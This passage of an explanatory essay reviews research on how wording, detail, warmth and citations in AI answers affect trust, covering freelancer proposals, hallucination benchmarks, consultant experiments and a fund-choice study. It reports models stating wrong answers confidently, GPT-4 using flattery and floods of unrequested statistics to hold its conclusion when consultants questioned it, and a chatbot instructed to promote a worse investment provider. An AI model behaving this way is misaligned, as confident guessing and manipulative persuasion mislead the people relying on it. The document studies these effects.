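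Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. They then compared the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the months after 26 March 2024, by which time the website had its own AI tool for writing proposals.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
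|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among those hired | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

The middle row shows that the value employers put on a tailored proposal fell by 42 per cent. The bottom row describes cue validity. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who wrote more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards there was no detectable relationship. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hired freelancers, but it is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

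In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that a signal can reveal ability if sending it is harder for less able people. Galdin and Silbert think tailoring had worked this way. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal produced a more tailored one. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores. Time spent on the proposal still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but employers could no longer identify the more careful applicants by reading their proposals.

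In the earlier period, employers responded to signs that an applicant had read and understood the job post. They showed no significant willingness to pay for a second group of qualities that included clear English and a professional tone. At least in this market, they seem to have relied much more on specificity than on fluency.

Galdin and Silbert also used a model of the earlier market to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These are estimates for an extreme case, and they rely on the model's assumptions about how freelancers would change their prices.

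Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023, using more than five million applications and a simpler measure of tailoring based on shared keywords. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on freelancers' past record, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in job completion, so the harm to employers may have been small, at least in the first five months.

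Both papers use data from the same website, so neither independently confirms the other. Other evidence points the same way but suggests a smaller effect. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues with job candidates and entrepreneurs, in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 per cent. That figure measures overall judgement, whereas the 52 per cent fall is in the use of a single sign, and people who lose one sign can still judge fairly well from the others.

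### What happened to scientific writing

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether complex prose is still a sign of a good scientific paper. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from three archives, dating from January 2018 to June 2024. To find papers written with AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human abstracts from before 2023 and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. Among papers posted since 2023, they tested whether those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published by June 2024.

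More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal in all three archives and in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Promotional language followed the same pattern. In terms of the example above, the ratio had fallen below 1, so a reader who still took elaborate prose as a good sign would do worse than one who ignored it.

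Complexity here means long sentences and long words, which is closer to the opposite of fluency as psychologists define it. The study is about prose that looks learned and may not apply to prose that is easy to read. It also has no independent measure of quality. Reviewers may have marked some papers down because they sounded machine-written, which would produce the same reversal even if the science was no worse. The scientists who used AI most may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the results suggest that the prose did not sway reviewers who examined the papers, though an editor who only skims abstracts is more likely to be misled by it.

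### Precise answers from models that don't know

The students in Yaniv and Foster's experiment mostly gave exact answers when they knew more. Whether the same is true of a chatbot depends on how it responds to questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The models cannot search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

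The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals to answer).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models have the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the benchmark, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. GPT-5 had a rate of 81 per cent in 2025, but this doesn't establish a trend, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

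A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of the questions right, more than any other model on the results page, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46. It must therefore have got about 22 per cent wrong, which is roughly 70 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got fewer right, about 59 per cent, but only 5 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer much more often.

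The difference affects how much a reader should trust an exact answer. Suppose that a model has an even chance of knowing the answer to a question, and that it always answers when it knows. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer it gives is right is 1 / (1 + r), where r is how often it guesses wrongly when it doesn't know. That chance is 63 per cent when r is 59 per cent, and 90 per cent when r is 11 per cent. A reader may not be able to tell from two equally exact answers which deserves more trust. Models that can look things up should do better than these figures, and the benchmark tests facts, not advice. But a model can supply a detail such as a forecast of "300 new customers by June" whether or not it has any basis for it.

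### When is the preference a bias?

Trusting detailed advice because it has usually been better is a reasonable inference. The inference becomes unreliable if that association disappears, but the reasoning was sound and new evidence should correct it. A bias is harder to excuse because it affects judgment even when the person has enough information to see that the feature means nothing. Zhang and Schwarz's participants knew that a number came from their own postcode, but familiar phrasing still made claims about it seem truer.

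The conjunction fallacy is also a mistake of this kind. A detailed plan can be evidence that its author knows the business and still be less likely to come true than the same plan with fewer details. The mistake is to think the detailed version is more probable because it makes us more confident in its author.

Employers on Freelancer.com seem mostly to have treated tailoring as evidence of quality. They valued tailored proposals when these predicted good work, and less once AI could write them. Cui and colleagues found that the change was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs, who presumably knew the market better. Recruiters also seem to adjust when they know about AI. In *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

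But employers on Freelancer.com did not fully adjust. In 2024 they still treated a more tailored proposal as worth an extra $14.85, even though tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job. They may have been slow to learn, in which case the figure should have kept falling, or they may like tailored proposals for their own sake. The data end too soon to distinguish between these explanations.

These employers also had unusually good conditions for learning, since most of the jobs took hours or days and they could see the finished work. A business owner choosing a strategy gets far less feedback and may be more open to persuasion. *When it pays to be clear* (van Horen, Wänke and Mussweiler, 2023) reports four studies in which concrete advertisements made products more appealing than abstract ones with similar content when people felt uncertain. The studies measured how appealing people found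 the products, not whether they believed the claims, but people also seek advice because they are uncertain.

Suppose the owner knows that the chatbot would have supplied a launch date and a customer forecast for almost any plan, good or bad. The date is still useful for organising the work, and the owner can still compare the forecast with the 1,000 extra customers the firm would need to break even. But neither is a reason to think the price cut is a good idea.

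## What happens when only the wording of an AI answer changes?

People who read a single AI answer can't tell how much its wording has influenced them, because they never see the same answer written another way. Experimenters can show different wordings of the same answer to different people and compare how many believe each one.

Most experiments of this kind use factual questions, since researchers can look up the answers. The texts mostly come from older models, such as GPT-4. Their age matters less than it would in a test of AI ability, because the experiments measure how people react to a text, and the researchers usually decided which answers would be wrong.

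### Eloquent and assertive answers

Communication scientists at Radboud University compared an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users gave both equally high ratings, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The tie means that eloquence raised the rating of wrong answers by as much as correctness raised the rating of curt ones. Suppose users gave a curt chatbot 4 out of 10 when it was wrong and 6 when it was right. The eloquent chatbot with wrong answers then also got 6. If an eloquent chatbot with right answers would have got 8, eloquence adds two points whether or not the answers are right, and users notice errors as well as before. If it would have got only 6, eloquence stops users from noticing errors at all. In both cases, a company that used ratings to choose between the eloquent chatbot that was wrong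 and the curt one that was right would have no reason to prefer the one that was right.

Curt answers also tend to be short, so the eloquent chatbot may owe some of its advantage to length.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and in either technical or simple language. Paid annotators marked fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. Because the models wrote a new answer each time, the assertive answers might have contained fewer errors. The researchers therefore compared the annotators' marks with more careful checks of their own, and concluded that annotators were more likely to overlook errors when an answer sounded assertive.

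### Longer answers and explanations

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. But a longer explanation usually contains more statements as well as more words, so their result doesn't show which of the two made people more confident.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. They counted any supporting detail as an explanation, whether or not it reflected how the model reached its answer. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Explanations made participants more willing to rely on an answer, and contradictions made them less willing. Participants also looked for sources to check the details.

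The team then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Each participant saw a mix of these eight combinations. Participants gave their own final answer to each question, so the researchers could see when they had gone along with Theta.

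Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they raised the false positive rate. Whether they also weakened discrimination depends on which increase was larger. Sources improved discrimination because they made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations.

In principle, an explanation should help people find mistakes because it gives them more to check, as the forecast in the price-cut plan did. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation.

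However, the contradictions occurred naturally in the models' explanations, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. For example, people may already have doubted the wrong answers to those three. Three explanations are also too few to show how often people notice contradictions in general.

When an answer included an explanation or sources, people were also more confident in their own final answer, thought Theta had justified its answer better, and said they were less likely to ask a follow-up question. If people behave this way with real chatbots, a detailed wrong answer may go uncorrected partly because they are less likely to ask a question that could expose the mistake.

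### Citations

The good result for sources depends on people using them, and most people did not in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 303 people to ask any ten questions on a website built for the experiment. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the website added no citations, one citation or five. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

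Some participants got relevant citations, which the website found by searching Google for pages that matched ChatGPT's answer. Others got random citations, taken from the search results for earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT had written its answer before the website added either kind, so neither was the source of the answer.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust about as much as five. A random citation is not evidence that an answer is right, so any trust it adds is misplaced.

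The effect was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the test that compared none, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, when about 300 people gave ten ratings each. Some people give high ratings to everything, and if a few more of them happened to be in the groups with citations, the difference could look like an effect of the citations.

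Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included citations, just under 10 per cent. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have lost trust when they saw an irrelevant address. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose whether to check.

Nobody graded ChatGPT's answers in this experiment, so it measures how much people trusted the answers, not how well they could tell good ones from bad. That may partly explain why citations look more harmful here than in the study by Kim and colleagues. If most of the answers were right, extra trust in them would often have helped people. Kim's participants also had a reason to look at the sources, because they had to answer a difficult question themselves, while Ding's participants only had to give a rating.

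### Warmth and politeness

A chatbot's manner can also change while its claims stay the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people rely more on a friendly chatbot. They recruited 199 participants online, and each answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could also question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools.

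The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier AI models had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. They kept one and wrote five more about topics where sources conflict or details are easy to confuse. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

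To keep the content the same, the researchers had a model rewrite each neutral answer in a warm style. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. About half the participants saw only warm answers, and the rest saw only neutral ones.

The table gives the estimated effect of the warm style. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, so someone who would otherwise agree with the chatbot half the time would agree 67 per cent of the time.

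| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Choosing the right answer, all questions | 1.2 | 0.225 |

The two rows are almost the same, which looks much more like an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong answers than a reduced ability to tell them apart. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that warmth makes people agree with a chatbot when it is wrong. One p-value falls just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other just above it, but that is no evidence that warmth affects the two kinds of answer differently. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for wrong answers runs from an odds ratio of about 1.1,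 which would hardly matter, to 3.9.

The third row is consistent with the first because rejecting bad advice didn't always improve people's scores. Each question had four options, and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer picked another wrong one.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people looked elsewhere for an answer, which seemed to depend mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

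*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study which also found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong. An experiment on politeness, however, found nearly the opposite. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students at a university and a military academy a quiz of 30 difficult questions. A total of 68 students had help from a neutral chatbot, 52 had help from a polite one, and 76 had no chatbot. The chatbots gave the right answer to 21 questions and a plausible wrong answer to the other nine. After each question, students learned whether they had got it right.

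| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, as published | 64% | 62% |
| Wrong answers accepted, as published | 25% | 20% |
| Average quiz score | 68% | 69% |
| Right answers accepted, recalculated | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted, recalculated | 83% | 67% |

The students with the polite chatbot accepted fewer wrong answers than those with the neutral one, and about as many right answers. Pak and colleagues measured how well the students told right answers from wrong ones using A′, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, a small but statistically significant difference.

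The table includes the last two rows because the published rates don't fit the quiz scores. A student who accepted 62 per cent of the 21 right answers and 20 per cent of the nine wrong ones could score at most 67 per cent, even if they chose the right option every time they rejected a wrong answer. The polite group averaged 69 per cent, and rounding can't explain the gap. The numbers fit if the published rates are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students accepted 83 per cent of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 67 per cent of the polite one's.

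If this recalculation is right, the students were much easier to mislead than the published figures suggest, but politeness also helped more. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers would be 8 points with the neutral chatbot and 22 points with the polite one. The direction of the result is the same under both the published and recalculated figures.

It is less clear that politeness was responsible. The researchers asked a chatbot to add politeness markers, such as "with respect", to the neutral answers, but it also made other changes. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle. The architect was Julia Morgan, but the wrong answer credited an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The neutral version tells the story of his secret work and lonely death in easy-to-read prose. The polite version tells it in awkward sentences, leaves out the high prices his drawings had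 supposedly fetched at auction, and ends by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the right answer expresses no such doubt. If other questions had similar problems, students may have rejected the polite wrong answers because they were less fluent or sounded less certain.

Students with the polite chatbot also found the quiz more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording attracted more attention, perhaps only because it was unusual. If so, awkward sentences could have had the same effect.

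The studies of warmth and politeness don't necessarily conflict. "Amazing question!" flatters the reader, while "with respect" is formal and slightly distant. The students also got feedback after every question, which gave them many chances to discover that their chatbot made mistakes. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that every pleasant style makes people more gullible.

Length probably doesn't explain the politeness result. The polite answers were eight to ten words longer on average, and the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that extra length makes people more confident in an answer, not less. But length could explain part of the effect of warmth, because the warm answers had an added opening and closing sentence.

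### Step-by-step instructions

Instructions for using software are more practical advice. They are often very specific, and users can test them at once. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people without AI expertise use two assistants to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. Both ran on GPT-4. One was a plain chatbot, and the other could also draw on the software's documentation and suggest better ways to phrase a request.

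One participant asked the plain chatbot how to make a shape move in a zigzag. It replied with numbered steps that named the tabs to open and the buttons to press. The fifth step was to scroll down and select the zigzag option, which did not exist. The participant looked for it, could not find it, and wondered why the user had to do the searching.

When an assistant gave wrong instructions, ten of the 16 participants couldn't match them to anything in the software, but tried to make the instructions work instead of suspecting an error. Several blamed their own inexperience, and six thought the assistant might be describing a different version of the software. Only three recognised that a language model may state things that aren't true.

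People in effect tested the instructions by trying to follow them, and the instructions failed. But after a failure, people recognize bad advice only if they blame the advice, and a business owner whose plan fails can blame many other things.

Participants also tended to overestimate the help they had received. The researchers rated the plain chatbot's guidance on the PowerPoint tasks as 37.5 per cent accurate and the better assistant's as 64.4 per cent accurate. Nobody fully completed a task with either. Yet eight of the 16 participants thought the plain chatbot's help with PowerPoint was accurate, and 12 thought the better assistant's was.

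Khurana and colleagues concluded that users couldn't recognise the difference in accuracy between the two assistants, because the difference between eight and 12 was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for such a small study, which could easily miss a real difference. On the same tasks, 14 participants trusted the better assistant and four trusted the plain one, a statistically significant difference. On the Excel tasks, trust did not differ significantly.

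The study shows what can happen when people follow detailed advice that is wrong. It can't show that numbered steps and named buttons made people more trusting, because the researchers compared two assistants that gave different advice and never varied the wording of the same advice.

### Has any experiment isolated specificity?

None of these experiments changed specificity while keeping everything else the same.

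| What the researchers varied | What changed with it |
|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | Probably the number of details |
| Presence of an explanation | Both detail and length |
| Presence of sources or citations | The opportunity to check the answer, or the appearance of one |
| Warmth | Some extra length, but little or no extra information |
| Politeness | Some extra length and, in at least one answer, fluency and detail |
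| The assistant that gave software help | The advice itself |

The strongest evidence that detail misleads people therefore comes from the study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. The study set the correctness of the answers independently of the explanations. But the explanations added both length and detail, so even a vague explanation might have had some of the same effect. People may also trust an AI more simply because it gives a reason.

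Specificity is hard to isolate because each added detail also adds a chance of error, so someone who trusts a more specific answer less may be reasoning well.

One solution is to vary a detail that is separate from the claim people judge. An experimenter could ask who designed Hearst Castle and give either the right answer, Julia Morgan, or a wrong one, Giancarlo Fabbroni. Each answer would come in two versions of equal length, one giving the start of construction as 1919 and the other as early in the twentieth century. Both dates are true, and neither is evidence about the architect. If more people believed the Fabbroni answer when it included the exact date, specificity would have misled them. If the exact date increased belief in the Fabbroni answer more than in the Morgan answer, it would also have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

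Such an experiment is harder to run with strategic advice because the details are often part of the recommendation. Cutting the price on 1 March is a different plan from cutting it some time in spring, and may have a different chance of success.

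## Do business plans and strategic recommendations mislead their judges too?

Investors and competition judges rarely find out how the plans they rejected would have turned out, but researchers followed both the winners and the losers of a large business-plan competition in Nigeria.

### A business-plan competition in Nigeria

The competition, YouWiN!, was open to Nigerians aged 40 or under who wanted to start or expand a firm. It attracted 23,844 applications in 2011, its first year. The organisers offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course, and 4,517 people then submitted full plans. These averaged 13,000 words, plus spreadsheets of financial projections. Of the 1,200 winners, 480 won on their scores and 720 won a random draw among the other semi-finalists. Winners received an average of almost $50,000.

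In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with outcomes three years later for about 2,100 of the entrants, roughly half of whom had won grants.

The judges were much better placed to assess quality than most people who read a chatbot's advice. All 20 were business experts who knew Nigeria, and they practised on sample plans first. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan, didn't know who had written it, and scored it out of 100 across ten criteria. They also saw large differences between the plans, with scores ranging from 30 to 91 among the winners and from 2 to 73 among the rest.

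These differences predicted almost nothing about how the entrants later fared. Among entrants without a grant, those with higher scores were no more likely to be running a firm three years later, and they had no more employees, sales or profits. Together, the score and whether the firm already existed at the start explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in each outcome. Winners with higher scores did have more employees, but they had also received larger grants. Once McKenzie and Sansone allowed for grant size, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

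The study can't show that good writing misled the judges, because McKenzie and Sansone didn't have the text of the plans and so couldn't test whether polished ones got higher marks. Other methods of prediction also did badly. Simple statistical models based on facts about the applicants, such as age, sex and score on a reasoning test, did somewhat better than the judges but explained less than 15 per cent of the variation. Machine learning, with 566 possible predictors, was no more accurate overall. Even the best models typically identified only a fifth of the firms that would end up in the top tenth. The applications may have contained too little information about which firms would succeed for judges to predict well, even if they had ignored the prose.

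The judges had some insight. Their marks for "ability to manage" predicted all four outcomes among entrants without a grant, mainly by predicting who would have a firm. The same marks predicted none of these outcomes among the grant winners, nearly all of whom were still in business. McKenzie and Sansone also mention a competition in Ghana in which judges' assessments had some predictive power. The firms there had been operating for nine years on average, whereas 63 per cent of the Nigerian entrants were trying to start one. The first round in Nigeria had also removed three-quarters of the applicants, and telling a hopeless plan from a good one is easier than ranking plans that have all passed a first test.

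The result is a reason to be cautious about using expert assessments as a substitute for ground truth in research on AI advice. The organisers had checked the marking by asking a British business school to re-mark 204 plans, and the two average scores differed by less than half a point out of 100. Such close averages show that the two teams were about equally strict, but the teams could still have preferred different plans, or plans that were no better than the others.

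### The chance that a detailed plan works

One reason plausible plans fail is that many things have to go right. Suppose a plan for entering a new market has eight steps, such as finding a supplier, getting a licence and hiring a local manager. Each step is necessary, each has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the steps are independent. The chance that the plan works is

0.9⁸ = 0.43.

A judge who checks the steps one at a time will find each likely to succeed, even though the plan as a whole will probably fail. For the plan to have an 80 per cent chance of success, each step would need a chance of about 97 per cent. Judges who commit the conjunction fallacy are misled further, because they think each extra step makes the plan *more* likely to succeed.

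The figure of 43 per cent applies when the steps succeed or fail independently. If one cause, such as the state of the economy, makes them all succeed or fail together, the chance that every step succeeds can be as high as 90 per cent. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it can be as low as 20 per cent.

It also assumes that one failure ends the plan, but a step may have a fallback, such as a second supplier. A fallback that works half the time it is needed raises the step's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent.

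| Fallbacks in the plan | Chance of completing a step that has one | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% |
| One step has a fallback that works 90% of the time | 99% | 47% |
| Every step has a fallback that works 50% of the time | 95% | 66% |
| Every step has a fallback that works 90% of the time | 99% | 92% |

A good fallback for one step hardly helps, because the other seven can still fail. But even mediocre fallbacks for every step make the plan more likely to succeed than to fail.

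Adding detail to a plan can therefore lower its chance of success, as a ninth necessary step would, or raise it, as naming a second supplier would. Leaving a step out of the document makes no difference if the firm still has to take it. A plan that mentions only three of the eight steps may seem to have a 73 per cent chance, but its real chance is still 43 per cent, and the reader is less likely to notice this than if all eight were listed.

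### Recommendations that follow fashion

A strategy can also be wrong for a particular firm even if the firm carries out every step. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested whether language models adapt their strategic advice to the firm that asks for it. They asked seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to make seven choices, each between two strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the choices.

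| Choice | What the firm has to decide |
|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Whether to look for new products and markets or get more out of existing ones |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | Whether head office or local units make decisions |
| Short term or long term | Whether to put results now ahead of later growth |
| Competition or collaboration | Whether to fight other firms or work with them |
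| Radical or incremental change | Whether to change a great deal at once or a little at a time |
| Differentiation or commodification | Whether to sell something distinctive or a standard product at a low price |
| Automation or augmentation | Whether machines should replace workers or help them |

The researchers varied the type of firm, for example a start-up or a conglomerate, and the wording of the question. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations. For most of the seven choices, the models nearly always picked the same side, although advice based on the circumstances should have varied with the firm. They recommended differentiation over low prices, augmentation over automation and the long term over the short term. The models differed notably from one another only on exploration versus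 exploitation. Asking for pros and cons often made no difference, and detailed descriptions of the company made the answers only modestly less one-sided.

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026) calls this "trendslop". The three researchers think the models absorbed the preferences from their training text, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commodification" has unpleasant ones. This is plausible, but counting a model's choices can't show where its preferences came from.

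It also doesn't show that the choices were wrong. A strategy may be fashionable because it usually works. Suppose that differentiation is the better choice for 70 out of 100 firms. A model that always recommends it will be right more often than an adviser who studies each firm carefully but picks the better strategy for only 65 of them. In the example of the software firm, a model that always advises against competing on price would have correctly advised the owner against the 20 per cent cut, even without doing the arithmetic.

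The model recommends differentiation both to the 70 firms that should adopt it and to the 30 that shouldn't, so an owner can't tell from the advice which group their firm is in. An owner who already knew that differentiation suits most firms learns nothing from asking.

The study is therefore evidence of weak advice. The researchers also warn that a model can "sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering everyone towards the same few trends. If so, owners may think the advice is based on their circumstances when it only mentions them. Testing this would require showing owners the recommendations and asking what they believed.

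When the models didn't have to choose between two strategies, they often recommended both, such as distinctive products and the lowest costs. A reader can find something to agree with in such an answer whatever the firm's situation, but a firm with limited money still has to choose between them.

### Consultants who worked with GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the experiment's two kinds of task.

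One task was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster, and human graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher. These grades are opinions about written work, so they could be higher because the ideas were better, the writing was better, or both.

The other task was a brand strategy case with a right answer. The spreadsheet figures suggested one conclusion, but remarks in the interview notes pointed to a different one. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the significance of the remarks.

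| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts | 60.0% | 40.0% |

Access to GPT-4 nearly doubled the share of wrong answers, and the introduction to prompts didn't prevent this. Most consultants without AI solved the case, and the researchers assigned the groups at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4's analysis led many consultants to an answer they would otherwise have rejected.

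The consultants were misled, but it is less clear what misled them. All those with AI access could get a fluent, detailed analysis, and none were given the same conclusion in a blunt sentence for comparison. Some may have found the analysis convincing, while others may have accepted it to save effort. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might well interpret the interview notes correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how professionals treat a plausible analysis than of how often AI now gets such a case wrong.

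A natural safeguard is to question the model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a related study of what happened when consultants did this. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick collected conversations in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each. Many asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, and the researchers classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

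GPT-4 typically first answered questions with more statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion. When consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mixture of arguments, reassurance and claims to credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users.

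Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question. If GPT-4's behaviour in this study is typical, asking one may not help much anyway. A justification is a useful check only if wrong answers are harder for a model to justify than right ones. If the model can produce equally impressive statistics for both, the statistics don't help a judge tell which answer is right.

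The study has serious limits, however. It covers one old model and one business case. The consultants decided for themselves how much to challenge GPT-4, so those who challenged it most may have differed from the rest, or had conversations that were already going badly. The study also counted persuasive tactics without measuring whether they worked, which would require comparing consultants' decisions after persuasive replies with their decisions after plain ones.

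A model is also right to defend a correct answer, because giving up every conclusion under pressure would mislead people who challenged it mistakenly. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that the case had a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's criticism. But the case resembles the one in the earlier experiment, where 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI reached the expected answer. If it was the same case, his doubt about the answer is less convincing, but he is right that persistence alone isn't a fault. The study documents persuasive replies but is much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

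### A choice between two funds

Researchers can avoid arguments about the right answer by giving people a decision in which one option is better whatever happens. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this with a choice between two investment funds.

Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest each time. They then chose between two providers, whose funds followed the same fictitious share index. Provider A charged 2 units on every payment and took 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units on every payment but took only 3 per cent at the end. If a participant invests x in each period, the fund is worth

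A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

where G depends only on how the index moves. Because G is the same for both, the better provider depends on x and not on luck. Someone who invests 45 units each time gets 39.1G from A and 37.8G from B. Someone who invests 100 gets 89.2G from A and 91.2G from B. The two are equal when x is 66.7, so A is better below that amount and B above it.

Anyone could work this out with a calculator, but only 64 per cent of the 300 participants who received no advice chose the better provider. Other participants discussed the choice with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. It had access to the fees and the amount each person was investing, and the researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two providers, which they picked at random. For half of these participants, the chatbot appeared to belong to their bank, and they knew that the bank could gain from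 their choice. Another group got advice from a person who would earn £2.50 if the participant chose a particular provider.

The table shows how often people chose the provider their adviser was supposed to promote. The last row gives the shares who chose the better and the worse provider without advice.

| Adviser | Better provider promoted | Worse provider promoted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
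| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 66% | 22 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Member of the public | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
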